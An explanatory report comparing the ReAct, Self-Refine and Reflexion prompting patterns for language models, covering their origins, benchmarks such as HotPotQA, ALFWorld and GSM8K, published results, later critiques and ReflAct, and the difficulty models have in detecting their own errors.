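# ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion: how three prompting patterns for language models differ and where each one works

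## What is a prompting pattern, and what came before these three?

A prompting pattern is a fixed procedure for using a language model without changing the model itself. It sets out what text to give the model, what to do with the output, and what to give it next. ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion are three such patterns. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) had a model criticise its own answer and rewrite it. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023) had a model write down a lesson after a failure and try again.

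Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton University co-wrote both ReAct and Reflexion. Several Reflexion experiments run ReAct as a component, so Reflexion is partly an extension of ReAct. Self-Refine came from a separate group, whose first author, Aman Madaan, was at Carnegie Mellon University.

### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model continues a given text, called the prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, and they stay fixed in ordinary use.

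Everything a model is given to work with must fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Later models can process far more, but the limit shaped the early patterns. Shinn and colleagues, for example, kept at most three written lessons in the prompt because of it.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made prompting a serious alternative to retraining. It compared prompts containing only an instruction (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), and an instruction with as many examples as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). For example, if a prompt lists some English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the most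 likely continuation is that word's translation. On TriviaQA, a trivia question dataset, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so anything the model picks up from a prompt is lost on the next call unless someone includes it again.

### Chain of thought and self-consistency

Ordinary few-shot examples pair a question with a bare answer, which works badly when the answer takes several steps to reach. In January 2022 a Google team changed the examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out the intermediate steps in each one, and the model then wrote out steps of its own before answering. One of their problems, slightly shortened, goes like this:

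- Problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many are there now?
- Answered directly: 27, which is wrong.
- Answered with a chain of thought: 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9.

Eight worked examples of this kind more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on a set of school mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues also tested why. The gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which added tokens without content, and when the reasoning came after the answer. The improvement therefore came from writing out the steps before answering. It appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more; smaller models wrote fluent but nonsensical reasoning. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records the later finding that a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can produce the same behaviour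 without examples.

Two months later much of the same team published self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the chain-of-thought prompt, sampled many chains instead of decoding one greedily, threw away the reasoning and took the most common final answer. For the cafeteria, three samples might run:

- 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9.
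- 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9. Answer: 9.
- 20 + 6 = 26, then 26 − 23 = 3. Answer: 3.

The vote returns 9. In symbols, given answers a₁ to aₘ from m samples, the method returns the a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(·) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples per question, the score of Google's PaLM model on the same school problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. That is a large gain for a method with no critic, memory or tools, though it generates about forty times as many tokens as a single chain.

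The vote works because wrong chains tend to reach different answers while right ones agree. If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, that mistake will win the vote. The method also needs answers that can be counted, so it doesn't suit tasks like writing an email, where no two samples will be identical. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its own solution, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote. The model gave its right and wrong solutions about the same probability, which was an early reason to doubt that a model can tell which of its answers are good.

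Self-consistency matters for the rest of this report because it is the obvious alternative use of the same computing budget. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classes repeated sampling as parallel scaling, which means making many independent attempts and then choosing among them. It places Self-Refine under sequential scaling, in which later steps build on earlier ones. It also describes internal scaling, in which training teaches the model to decide how long to reason. Models trained this way are now usually called reasoning models.

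### Agents, attempts and trajectories

Chain of thought and self-consistency both end with an answer. In the ReAct and Reflexion papers, an agent is a model in a loop with an environment, which may be a search engine, a shopping site, a simulated house or a code interpreter. The model writes an action, such as a search query or "open drawer 1". Software carries out the action and returns an observation, such as the first sentences of a Wikipedia page or the contents of the drawer. The observation goes into the prompt, and the model writes its next action.

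Yao and colleagues formalize this. At step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the observations and actions so far, and it chooses an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). The policy is the language model reading its prompt. They also let the model write thoughts, which are text that joins the context but doesn't affect the outside world, so no observation comes back. If the task is to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, "lamps are usually on desks, so I will check the desks first" is a thought, and "go to desk 1" is an action.

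An attempt is one run at a task, from the question to a final answer or failure. Shinn and colleagues call it a trial. The trajectory is the full record of an attempt's thoughts, actions and observations, in order.

### The gap each pattern was meant to fill

A chain of thought can draw only on the prompt and what the model learned in training. If the model gets a fact wrong in the first step, the later steps build on the error, and no outside information comes in to correct it. Before ReAct, OpenAI's WebGPT had browsed the web to answer questions, and Google's SayCan had picked actions for a robot. Yao and colleagues thought that such systems did little explicit reasoning in words about their goals, and that the work on reasoning gave models no way to interact with the outside world, so they combined reasoning and acting in ReAct.

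Self-Refine addresses the problem that a model's first draft goes unchecked. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a model generating a solution token by token has no way to correct its own errors, so a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. They trained a second model, a verifier, to score 100 candidate solutions and keep the best, but training it takes a large set of problems with known answers. Madaan and colleagues wanted a method that needed no training, and based it on how people revise their writing. For example, someone drafts "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it sounds rude, and softens it. There was some reason to hope that revision would also help with reasoning. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to wrong answers, they judged 46% to be almost right, with only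 a slip in arithmetic or a missing step. The other 54% contained serious misunderstandings, which a quick second look seems less likely to fix.

Reflexion is meant to help an agent learn from failed attempts at a task. An agent that retries with the same weights and the same prompt can do better only by chance. The standard solution is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to success or failure, but it needs many training samples and a lot of computation. Shinn and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and added what the agent learned from the failure to its next prompt.

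### Six benchmarks and two ways of scoring

Most of the evidence on the three patterns comes from a handful of test sets.

HotPotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of about 113,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote so that answering generally takes facts from two Wikipedia articles. For example, answering one question requires identifying the member of the band Mother Love Bone who died just before its album came out, then finding the name of that singer's previous band (Malfunkshun). FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 short claims to label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or undecidable from it, so guessing gets about a third right.

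The school mathematics problems mentioned above come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The test is now easy for strong models. GPT-4 solved 92.9% of the problems in the baseline runs of Madaan and colleagues in 2023, so a prompting pattern has little room to improve a strong model's score.

In *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), an agent does household chores, such as heating an object in the microwave and putting it away, in a text-only simulated home. There are six types of chore, and researchers usually report results on 134 games set in rooms that do not occur in the training data. When an action fails, the agent sees only "Nothing happens", and Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent which always takes its most likely action tends to repeat the same mistake. *WebShop* (2022), which Yao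 and Narasimhan also co-wrote, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a written request. Its average score gives credit for each requested attribute, while its success rate counts only purchases that meet every requirement. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks in which the model writes a function from a description. Unit tests (small programs that run the function on set inputs and compare the results with the expected ones) determine whether it works.

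Some of the older sets are still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), on question answering with automatically built knowledge graphs, uses 500 HotPotQA questions, and *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses ALFWorld.

Researchers usually score HotPotQA by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the one in the key, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The definition comes from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading test by Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues. People scored only 77.0% on SQuAD by this strict measure, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. Yao and colleagues checked by hand a sample of HotPotQA answers that had failed exact match, and found that 29% of those from ReAct and 28% of those from chain of thought were correct but worded differently from the key. Exact match therefore understates how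 much the systems got right, but comparisons between the two methods are less affected because both lose about the same share.

For code, the usual measure is pass@1, the percentage of problems for which the single program a system submits passes the benchmark's tests. Shinn and colleagues let their system revise a program several times before submitting it, but still report pass@1 on the grounds that the system never consulted those tests. A related measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k programs passes. Cobbe and colleagues used the same idea for mathematics and called it test@N. These measures give the percentage of problems for which at least one sample is correct, but a user without the tests would still have to find that sample.

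### Who says that the answer is wrong

Every pattern that retries or revises needs a correctness signal, which tells the system whether its answer is right. The signal may come from outside the model, such as from an answer key, a unit test, or a rule that stops an agent after thirty actions. It may also be the model's own judgement, given when the prompt asks whether the answer looks right. Revising on that judgement alone is called intrinsic self-correction. A signal from a benchmark's answer key is called an oracle label. A system that uses oracle labels to decide when to stop retrying has help that is unavailable in practice, because a user who already had the answer would not need the model.

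The result can depend on the source of the signal. Madaan and colleagues report that on GSM8K, Self-Refine gained at most 0.2 percentage points when the model judged its own work, but more than five when an external source indicated that the current answer was wrong. In a mixed case, Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own unit tests for each programming task and then ran them. The interpreter's pass or fail result comes from outside the model, but the model may write a test that expects the wrong output, and a correct program will fail that test.

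## How does ReAct combine thinking with acting?

An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set A that its environment defines, such as the search queries or household commands that the software accepts. Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language, and an action taken from L is called a thought. After an ordinary action, the agent adds the action and the resulting observation to its context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). A thought produces no observation, so the agent adds only the thought, giving cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

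A thought adds no new information about the world, but it can help the model choose its next action. That choice may take several inferences, and a model that has to name the action immediately must make them all at once. If the model first writes down an intermediate conclusion, that conclusion becomes part of the text from which it predicts the action.

There is no limit to the sentences an agent can write in L, so an agent starting from scratch would struggle to learn which ones are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that could already write sensible English, and didn't train it further. Their prompts included complete example trajectories, six for HotPotQA and three for FEVER, and adding more didn't help. A person wrote each example by solving the task and typing out their thoughts between actions.

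### A Wikipedia question, step by step

For HotPotQA and FEVER, the set A contains three actions:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title, or five similar titles if no such page exists.
- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- finish[answer] submits an answer and ends the attempt.

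Yao and colleagues deliberately gave the model tools that were much worse at finding relevant passages than the search engines of the time, so that it would have to reason about what to look for.

One of the examples in their prompt asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The trajectory, which a person wrote, goes like this:

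1. The opening thought is a plan: search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The action is search[Colorado orogeny], which returns a general description.
2. The next thought notes that the description doesn't mention an eastern sector. The action lookup[eastern sector] returns a sentence saying that this sector extends into the High Plains.
3. The question is now about the elevation of the High Plains. The action search[High Plains] returns only a notice that the name can mean two different regions.
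4. A short thought picks the American one. The action search[High Plains (United States)] returns a passage saying that the land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The last thought states that this answers the question, and the action is finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft].

The question doesn't mention "High Plains", so nobody could have planned the third search without the result of the second action. In the fourth step, the model reasons from an unhelpful result to a better query. Yao and colleagues call using actions to inform reasoning "act to reason" and using reasoning to guide actions "reason to act".

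### When the model writes a thought

In the question-answering tasks, a thought comes before every action. Yao and colleagues call these dense thoughts. A household game in ALFWorld can take more than 50 actions, most of which need no comment, so its examples contain only occasional, or sparse, thoughts. The model decides when to write one. These thoughts break the goal into parts, note when a part is finished, pick the next part, or use common sense about where an object is likely to be. The game returns "OK." after each thought, which gives the model no new information.

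In one game, a ReAct agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. It began by writing two thoughts. The first listed the steps (find a knife, take it, clean it at the sink, put it down), and the second listed places where a knife might be. The agent then visited eleven places without writing another thought. When it saw a knife, it wrote that it should take it, and after taking it, that it should go to the sink next. It finished the task.

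Yao and colleagues ran the same game with an act-only agent, whose prompt contained the same kind of examples with the thoughts removed. It found the knife on its second move, then tried to clean it in the sink while standing at a countertop, and the game returned "Nothing happens". For the rest of the attempt, the agent went round the same three countertops repeating the same failed commands and never went to the sink.

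### The original results

The table gives the 2022 results for PaLM-540B, with exact match for HotPotQA and accuracy for FEVER. Self-consistency uses 21 samples here.

| Method | HotPotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |
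| ReAct, then self-consistency if ReAct doesn't finish | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct beat the act-only prompt by about two points on both tests. It beat chain of thought by 4.6 points on FEVER but trailed it by two on HotPotQA, even though chain of thought could not look anything up. Yao and colleagues explain the gain on FEVER by noting that a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail, such as a date, which the model has to look up. Plain self-consistency, with no access to Wikipedia, beat ReAct by six points on HotPotQA and came within half a point of it on FEVER. All these prompts scored far below the best systems trained for each task, which reached 67.5% on HotPotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

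The gains were larger in the interactive tasks. For each type of ALFWorld chore, Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories and made six prompts, one for each way of choosing and ordering two of them. ReAct completed 71% of the 134 games with its best prompt, 57% on average and 48% with its worst. The best act-only prompt reached 45%. BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar and colleagues had trained on 100,000 expert trajectories per type of chore, reached 37%. ReAct's best and worst prompts were 23 points apart, although they differed only in which two examples they used and in what order.

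In WebShop, with a single example in the prompt, ReAct bought a fully correct product for 40.0% of requests, compared with 30.1% for the act-only prompt. An agent trained to imitate 1,012 human shopping sessions succeeded on 29.1%, one with additional reinforcement learning on 28.7%, and human experts on 59.6%. One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips. The act-only agent bought the first search result, a strawberry banana product priced above the buyer's limit. The ReAct agent wrote down why each of the first three results didn't match, opened the one most likely to come in other flavours, and found the right flavour and pack size there.

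ReAct also worked with a GPT-3 model, which completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld games using the same prompts as PaLM. Smaller models evidently had more trouble learning to switch between thoughts and actions from the six examples in a prompt. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion weights, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods that Yao and colleagues compared on HotPotQA. After they retrained these models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four, and the retrained 62-billion model did better than the 540-billion model did with any of the prompts.

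### How ReAct and chain of thought fail

To find out why ReAct lost to chain of thought on HotPotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method, and labelled them by hand. The wrong answers broke down as follows:

| Cause of failure | ReAct (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts or reasoning | 0 | 56 |
| Faulty reasoning | 47 | 16 |
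| Search returned nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Right answer, worded differently from the key | 29 | 28 |

The largest problem with chain of thought was made-up facts. For example, the model gave 1916 as the year a journal from an organization in the Bronx first appeared, but the correct year was 1909. ReAct had no failures of this kind in the sample, but it made reasoning errors about three times as often and also failed because of poor search results. ReAct's advantage and disadvantages roughly cancelled out, which fits the two methods' similar overall scores.

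The zero applies only to those 50 failures. Among ReAct's correct answers, 6% were based on made-up facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain of thought. When asked which of two board games, San Marco and About Time, came out first, ReAct found a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead of the games. It concluded that San Marco was older, which was correct by chance. Yao and colleagues also show an ALFWorld game that ReAct lost because one of its thoughts contained a made-up claim. When a person deleted that claim and added a hint to a later thought, the agent completed the task.

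In one type of "faulty reasoning" error, which doesn't occur with chain of thought, the model keeps repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding was the cause. A language model tends to continue a pattern in its context, each repetition strengthens the pattern, and greedy decoding has no randomness to break the cycle. They suggested trying other decoding methods but did not test any.

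Since the two methods failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them with two fallback rules:

- Start with ReAct, and switch to self-consistency if ReAct has not finished after seven steps on HotPotQA or five on FEVER. Longer attempts were rarely worth continuing: of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer, only about 1% took that many steps.
- Start with self-consistency, and switch to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half of the n votes. A split vote suggests that the model doesn't know the answer and should look it up.

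Neither rule needs to know the correct answer. They treat an unfinished attempt or a split vote as a sign of trouble, so they can't catch a wrong answer that the model reaches quickly or consistently. The combinations needed only three to five sampled chains to match self-consistency with 21, but that count leaves out the ReAct attempts, so the combinations may not have used less compute overall.

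### Do the thoughts matter, or the examples?

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati of Arizona State University challenged the usual explanation of ReAct's success in ALFWorld. They kept the original code and changed only the examples in the prompt. They later published an extended, peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which includes act-only runs and WebShop experiments. The numbers below come from the later version.

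They changed the examples in three ways. To test whether thoughts need to alternate with actions, they moved all the thoughts to the start, as in a chain of thought. To test whether the content of the thoughts matters, they replaced them with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", or added failed actions to the examples. To test how closely the examples must resemble the task, they swapped the names of objects and places for synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or took one or both examples from a different type of chore. The table shows the percentage of games completed.

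| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One example from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
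| Both examples from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, but GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 because of the cost. Claude's score fell by 6.6 percentage points when the thoughts were placed at the start, which is a difference of four games.

The strongest result is in the last row, where all four models' success rates fell below 7%. The chores share most of their actions, so a person who had seen how to heat an apple would have no trouble cooling one. In a related test, Bhambri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two there. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. They conclude that the model is mostly copying the pattern of a matching example, which they call approximate retrieval, and that ReAct's performance depends on someone supplying examples of exactly the right type.

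This weakness isn't specific to ReAct's alternating format. When all the thoughts came at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% if both examples came from another chore. A partial remedy is to include one example of every chore in the prompt. The three models that could fit this prompt into their context windows scored about as well with it as with the original. This works if the designer knows in advance what types of task will come up.

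There is also fairly good evidence that alternation is unnecessary, at least for ALFWorld, where three of the four models did better with the thoughts at the start. But household chores follow a predictable order, so the agent can plan them before seeing anything. It could not plan the Colorado question this way, because the name of the region came from a search result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about questions of that kind.

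The claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters is weaker. The placebo helped two models and hurt two, and Claude lost almost half of its successes. GPT-3.5 Instruct scored 41.0% with the placebo. That was 3.7 points below its ReAct score of 44.7% in the 2024 version, but the later version gives a ReAct score of 50.7%, which makes the drop nearly ten points. Yao and colleagues had also tested the effect of content on PaLM. When they limited the thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, in the style of an earlier robotics system called Inner Monologue, the best result fell from 71% to 53%.

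### Acting with and without thoughts on newer models

The resemblance between examples and task cannot explain why ReAct beat the act-only prompt in the original study, because both prompts used the same trajectories. Bhambri and colleagues ran both prompts on other models, as did two later papers, *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) and *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so their results show whether the gap appears there too. The table gives ALFWorld success rates, which are comparable only within a row because the set-ups differ.

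| Model | Act-only (%) | ReAct (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, best prompts | 45 | 71 | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | Bhambri and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | Bhambri and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | Bhambri and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | Bhambri and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | Kim and colleagues |
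| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | Kim and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 79.9 | 85.1 | Zhao and colleagues |

Thoughts helped eight of the ten models, usually by 5 to 15 points. GPT-4 is a striking exception, though the prompt's format may explain part of that result. Bhambri and colleagues left GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B out of their ALFWorld table because both scored zero with every prompt, including the act-only one. Kim and colleagues got 85.1% and 29.1% from the same two models with ReAct. A model that scores zero with every prompt is probably failing to write its commands in the form the game accepts, and a milder form of this problem could have lowered other scores in Bhambri and colleagues' study.

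In other environments, the thoughts sometimes made results worse. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-flash made fully correct purchases in 18% of WebShop tasks without thoughts and 12% with them. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, it solved ten of 60 tasks without thoughts and three with them. Bhambri and colleagues also tested ReAct on WebShop and got between 1% and 8%, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 40%. They attributed the low scores to requests that did not resemble the example in the prompt. But their act-only runs also scored 1% to 8%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the thoughts from whatever else went wrong.

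The 2024 objection applies to ALFWorld, where ReAct's high success rate required examples of the right chore and so doesn't show that a model can work out an unfamiliar one. The WebShop result is in doubt because neither later team came near the original 40%. Verma and colleagues did not test question answering, so their work does not affect the HotPotQA and FEVER results. The hand-labelled error study and the gains from the fallback rules therefore still stand as measurements of a 2022 model.

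### ReflAct: checking the state against the goal

Kim and colleagues argued instead that the problem with ReAct is that its thoughts strongly influence the next action but often don't reflect the situation. To measure this influence, they calculated the entropy of the model's choice of action, H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one action and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. Llama 3.1 8B's average entropy over the 134 ALFWorld games was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them.

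A thought makes the model favor one action much more strongly, whether the thought is right or wrong. In one game, Kim and colleagues inserted their own thoughts just after the agent had opened a microwave to heat an apple. A relevant thought made the right action more likely, and thoughts with false or conflicting information made wrong actions more likely. This helps explain how thoughts can raise the average score and still cause new failures. With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, ReAct lost some games that the act-only agent won.

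They traced such failures to two habits. The agent loses track of its state, for example by returning to a cabinet it has already searched or assuming it holds an object it never picked up. It also plans only the next move, without relating it to the goal. ReflAct changes the instruction to address both. Before each action, the model must "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". This check happens during an attempt, whereas in Reflexion the model writes its reflections after a failed one. A ReAct thought might be "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." With ReflAct, the model leaves out the next move and writes that the agent is at cabinet 2, has found the spray bottle, and is now closer to its goal of placing the bottle on the toilet.

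A ReflAct agent made the same mistake that the act-only agent got stuck on with the knife when it tried to cool a lettuce with the fridge while standing at a countertop. Nothing happened. It then wrote that it was at the countertop holding the lettuce and needed to be at the fridge, went there, and cooled the lettuce.

With GPT-4o, ReflAct completed 93.3% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 85.1% for ReAct and 85.8% for an agent that wrote one plan at the start and then only acted. The gain over ReAct was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 29.1% to 60.5%, and smallest for Llama 3.1 70B, which went from 81.3% to 83.6%. GPT-4o improved from 20% to 35% in Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, but only from 55.9% to 57.8% in ScienceWorld.

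Kim and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to test which part of the instruction mattered. The model did worse than with ordinary ReAct when told to state its situation, its goal, or both. When it also had to give a thought about its next action, it beat ReAct in ALFWorld but not in the other two environments. Only the instruction to relate its situation to its goal helped in all three. That instruction makes the output slightly longer, and they did not try it on mathematics or code.

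The improvement did not carry over to a later test. Zhao and colleagues compared ReAct and ReflAct on 60 ScienceWorld tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-flash with the same examples, step limit and other settings. Each method solved three tasks. ReflAct made somewhat more progress on the tasks it failed, and its average score, which gives credit for partial completion, was 31.9 out of 100 against ReAct's 27.5. ReflAct also took fewer steps per task (17.9 against 24.5) but used about 11% more tokens.

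Zhao and colleagues caution that this result applies only to their set-up, and their own numbers for ReflAct vary. In their main comparison, also on 60 ScienceWorld tasks, ReflAct had eight successes and an average score of 44.1. In the same comparison on ALFWorld, ReflAct reached 71.6% and ReAct 85.1%, whereas Kim and colleagues found ReflAct ahead with GPT-4o. So the benefit of checking the state against the goal seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

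Zhao and colleagues attribute many of the ScienceWorld failures to a single irreversible mistake. Some tasks require the agent to use "focus" on the thermometer before the substance it is measuring, and the wrong order can end the attempt immediately. An agent can make this mistake even when it has correctly tracked its location and goal.

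## How does Self-Refine critique and rewrite its own answer?

ReflAct has the model check its progress before each action. In Self-Refine, the model first writes a complete answer, then checks it without using tools or other outside information.

Let M be the model, x the task, and ‖ the joining of two texts end to end. Madaan and colleagues define three steps, each with its own prompt p:

1. Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
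2. Feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
3. Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until a stop condition, stop(fbₜ, t), holds. The condition can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a high enough score. The experiments allowed at most four rounds. When the model writes feedback, it receives only the task and the current draft. When it revises, it also receives every earlier draft and critique, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake.

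The prompts for answering, feedback and revision all contain worked examples. The answering examples pair a task with an answer, the feedback examples add a critique, and the revision examples add both a critique and an improved answer. For mathematics, Madaan and colleagues took two problems that OpenAI's Codex model had got wrong and wrote the diagnoses and corrected solutions by hand. They wanted the model to imitate feedback that is actionable, meaning it proposes a concrete change, and specific, meaning it identifies the words or lines to change.

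One of their illustrations is a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first draft uses a loop:

```
def sum(n):
    res = 0
    for i in range(n+1):
        res += i
    return res
```

The feedback is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. This is specific because it identifies the loop as the problem, and actionable because it gives the replacement. The revision follows it:

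```
def sum_faster(n):
    return (n*(n+1))//2
```

For n = 100, the loop performs 101 additions to reach 5,050. The formula needs only one addition, one multiplication and one division, however large n is.

In some tasks the feedback includes scores. In the acronym task, the model gives up to five points for each of five qualities, such as ease of pronunciation. In one run its first attempt, USTACCSF, scored 11 out of 25, followed by TACC-SIM with 17, TACCSF with 12 and TACC-SIMF with 17. Because a later version can be worse, the system returns the highest-scoring version instead of the last. In the dialogue task it chooses only among the revisions, so it can't return the first draft even if it scored best.

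### The original results

Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks. Sentiment reversal means rewriting a review so that praise becomes criticism or vice versa, and constrained writing means writing a text that contains 20 to 30 given words. Each cell below shows the first draft's result, then Self-Refine's. "GPT-3.5" is the model text-davinci-003, and "ChatGPT" is gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
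|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | Share of votes (%) | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue response | Share of votes (%) | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Acronyms | Share of votes (%) | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | Well-named variables (%) | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Code optimization | Programs made faster (%) | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
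| Constrained writing | Coverage of the words (%) | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved (%) | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

With GPT-4 on dialogue, the judge preferred the refined reply about three times as often as the first draft, by 74.6% to 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 49.2 points, which is easy to misread because both shares come from the same head-to-head vote and add up to 100. Two equally good sets of replies would have received 50% each.

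That judge was also a language model, identified as GPT-4 in the paper's main text but as text-davinci-003 in its appendix on dialogue. Human raters reached a similar verdict. In 100 conversations, they preferred GPT-4's refined reply in 54 and its first draft in 16, and had no preference in 30. Madaan and colleagues also compared outputs blind themselves, and favored the refined version by 75% to 21% for sentiment reversal and by 45% to 12% for acronyms. They put the match between GPT-4's choices and human ones at 82% for sentiment reversal, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms.

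In sentiment reversal, GPT-3.5's first drafts nearly always had the right sentiment already, and voters chose the reviews with stronger, more colorful language. When the target was negative, a separate sentiment classifier rated 92% of first drafts as negative, compared with 93.6% after refinement. When the target was positive, it rated all the reviews as positive both before and after refinement.

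Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the gain came just from producing more text. They had ChatGPT write four independent drafts, and people still preferred the refined output to all four. This is some evidence that the feedback matters, but only for tasks judged by preference.

### Finding the error is the hard part

ChatGPT rarely detected errors in its mathematics. Its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions. It had solved 74.8% of the problems, so about a quarter of its solutions were wrong. Because it criticised only 6% of all solutions, at least three-quarters of the wrong ones passed its check. Madaan and colleagues explain that a mathematical error may sit in a single line, and that wrong reasoning can look consistent.

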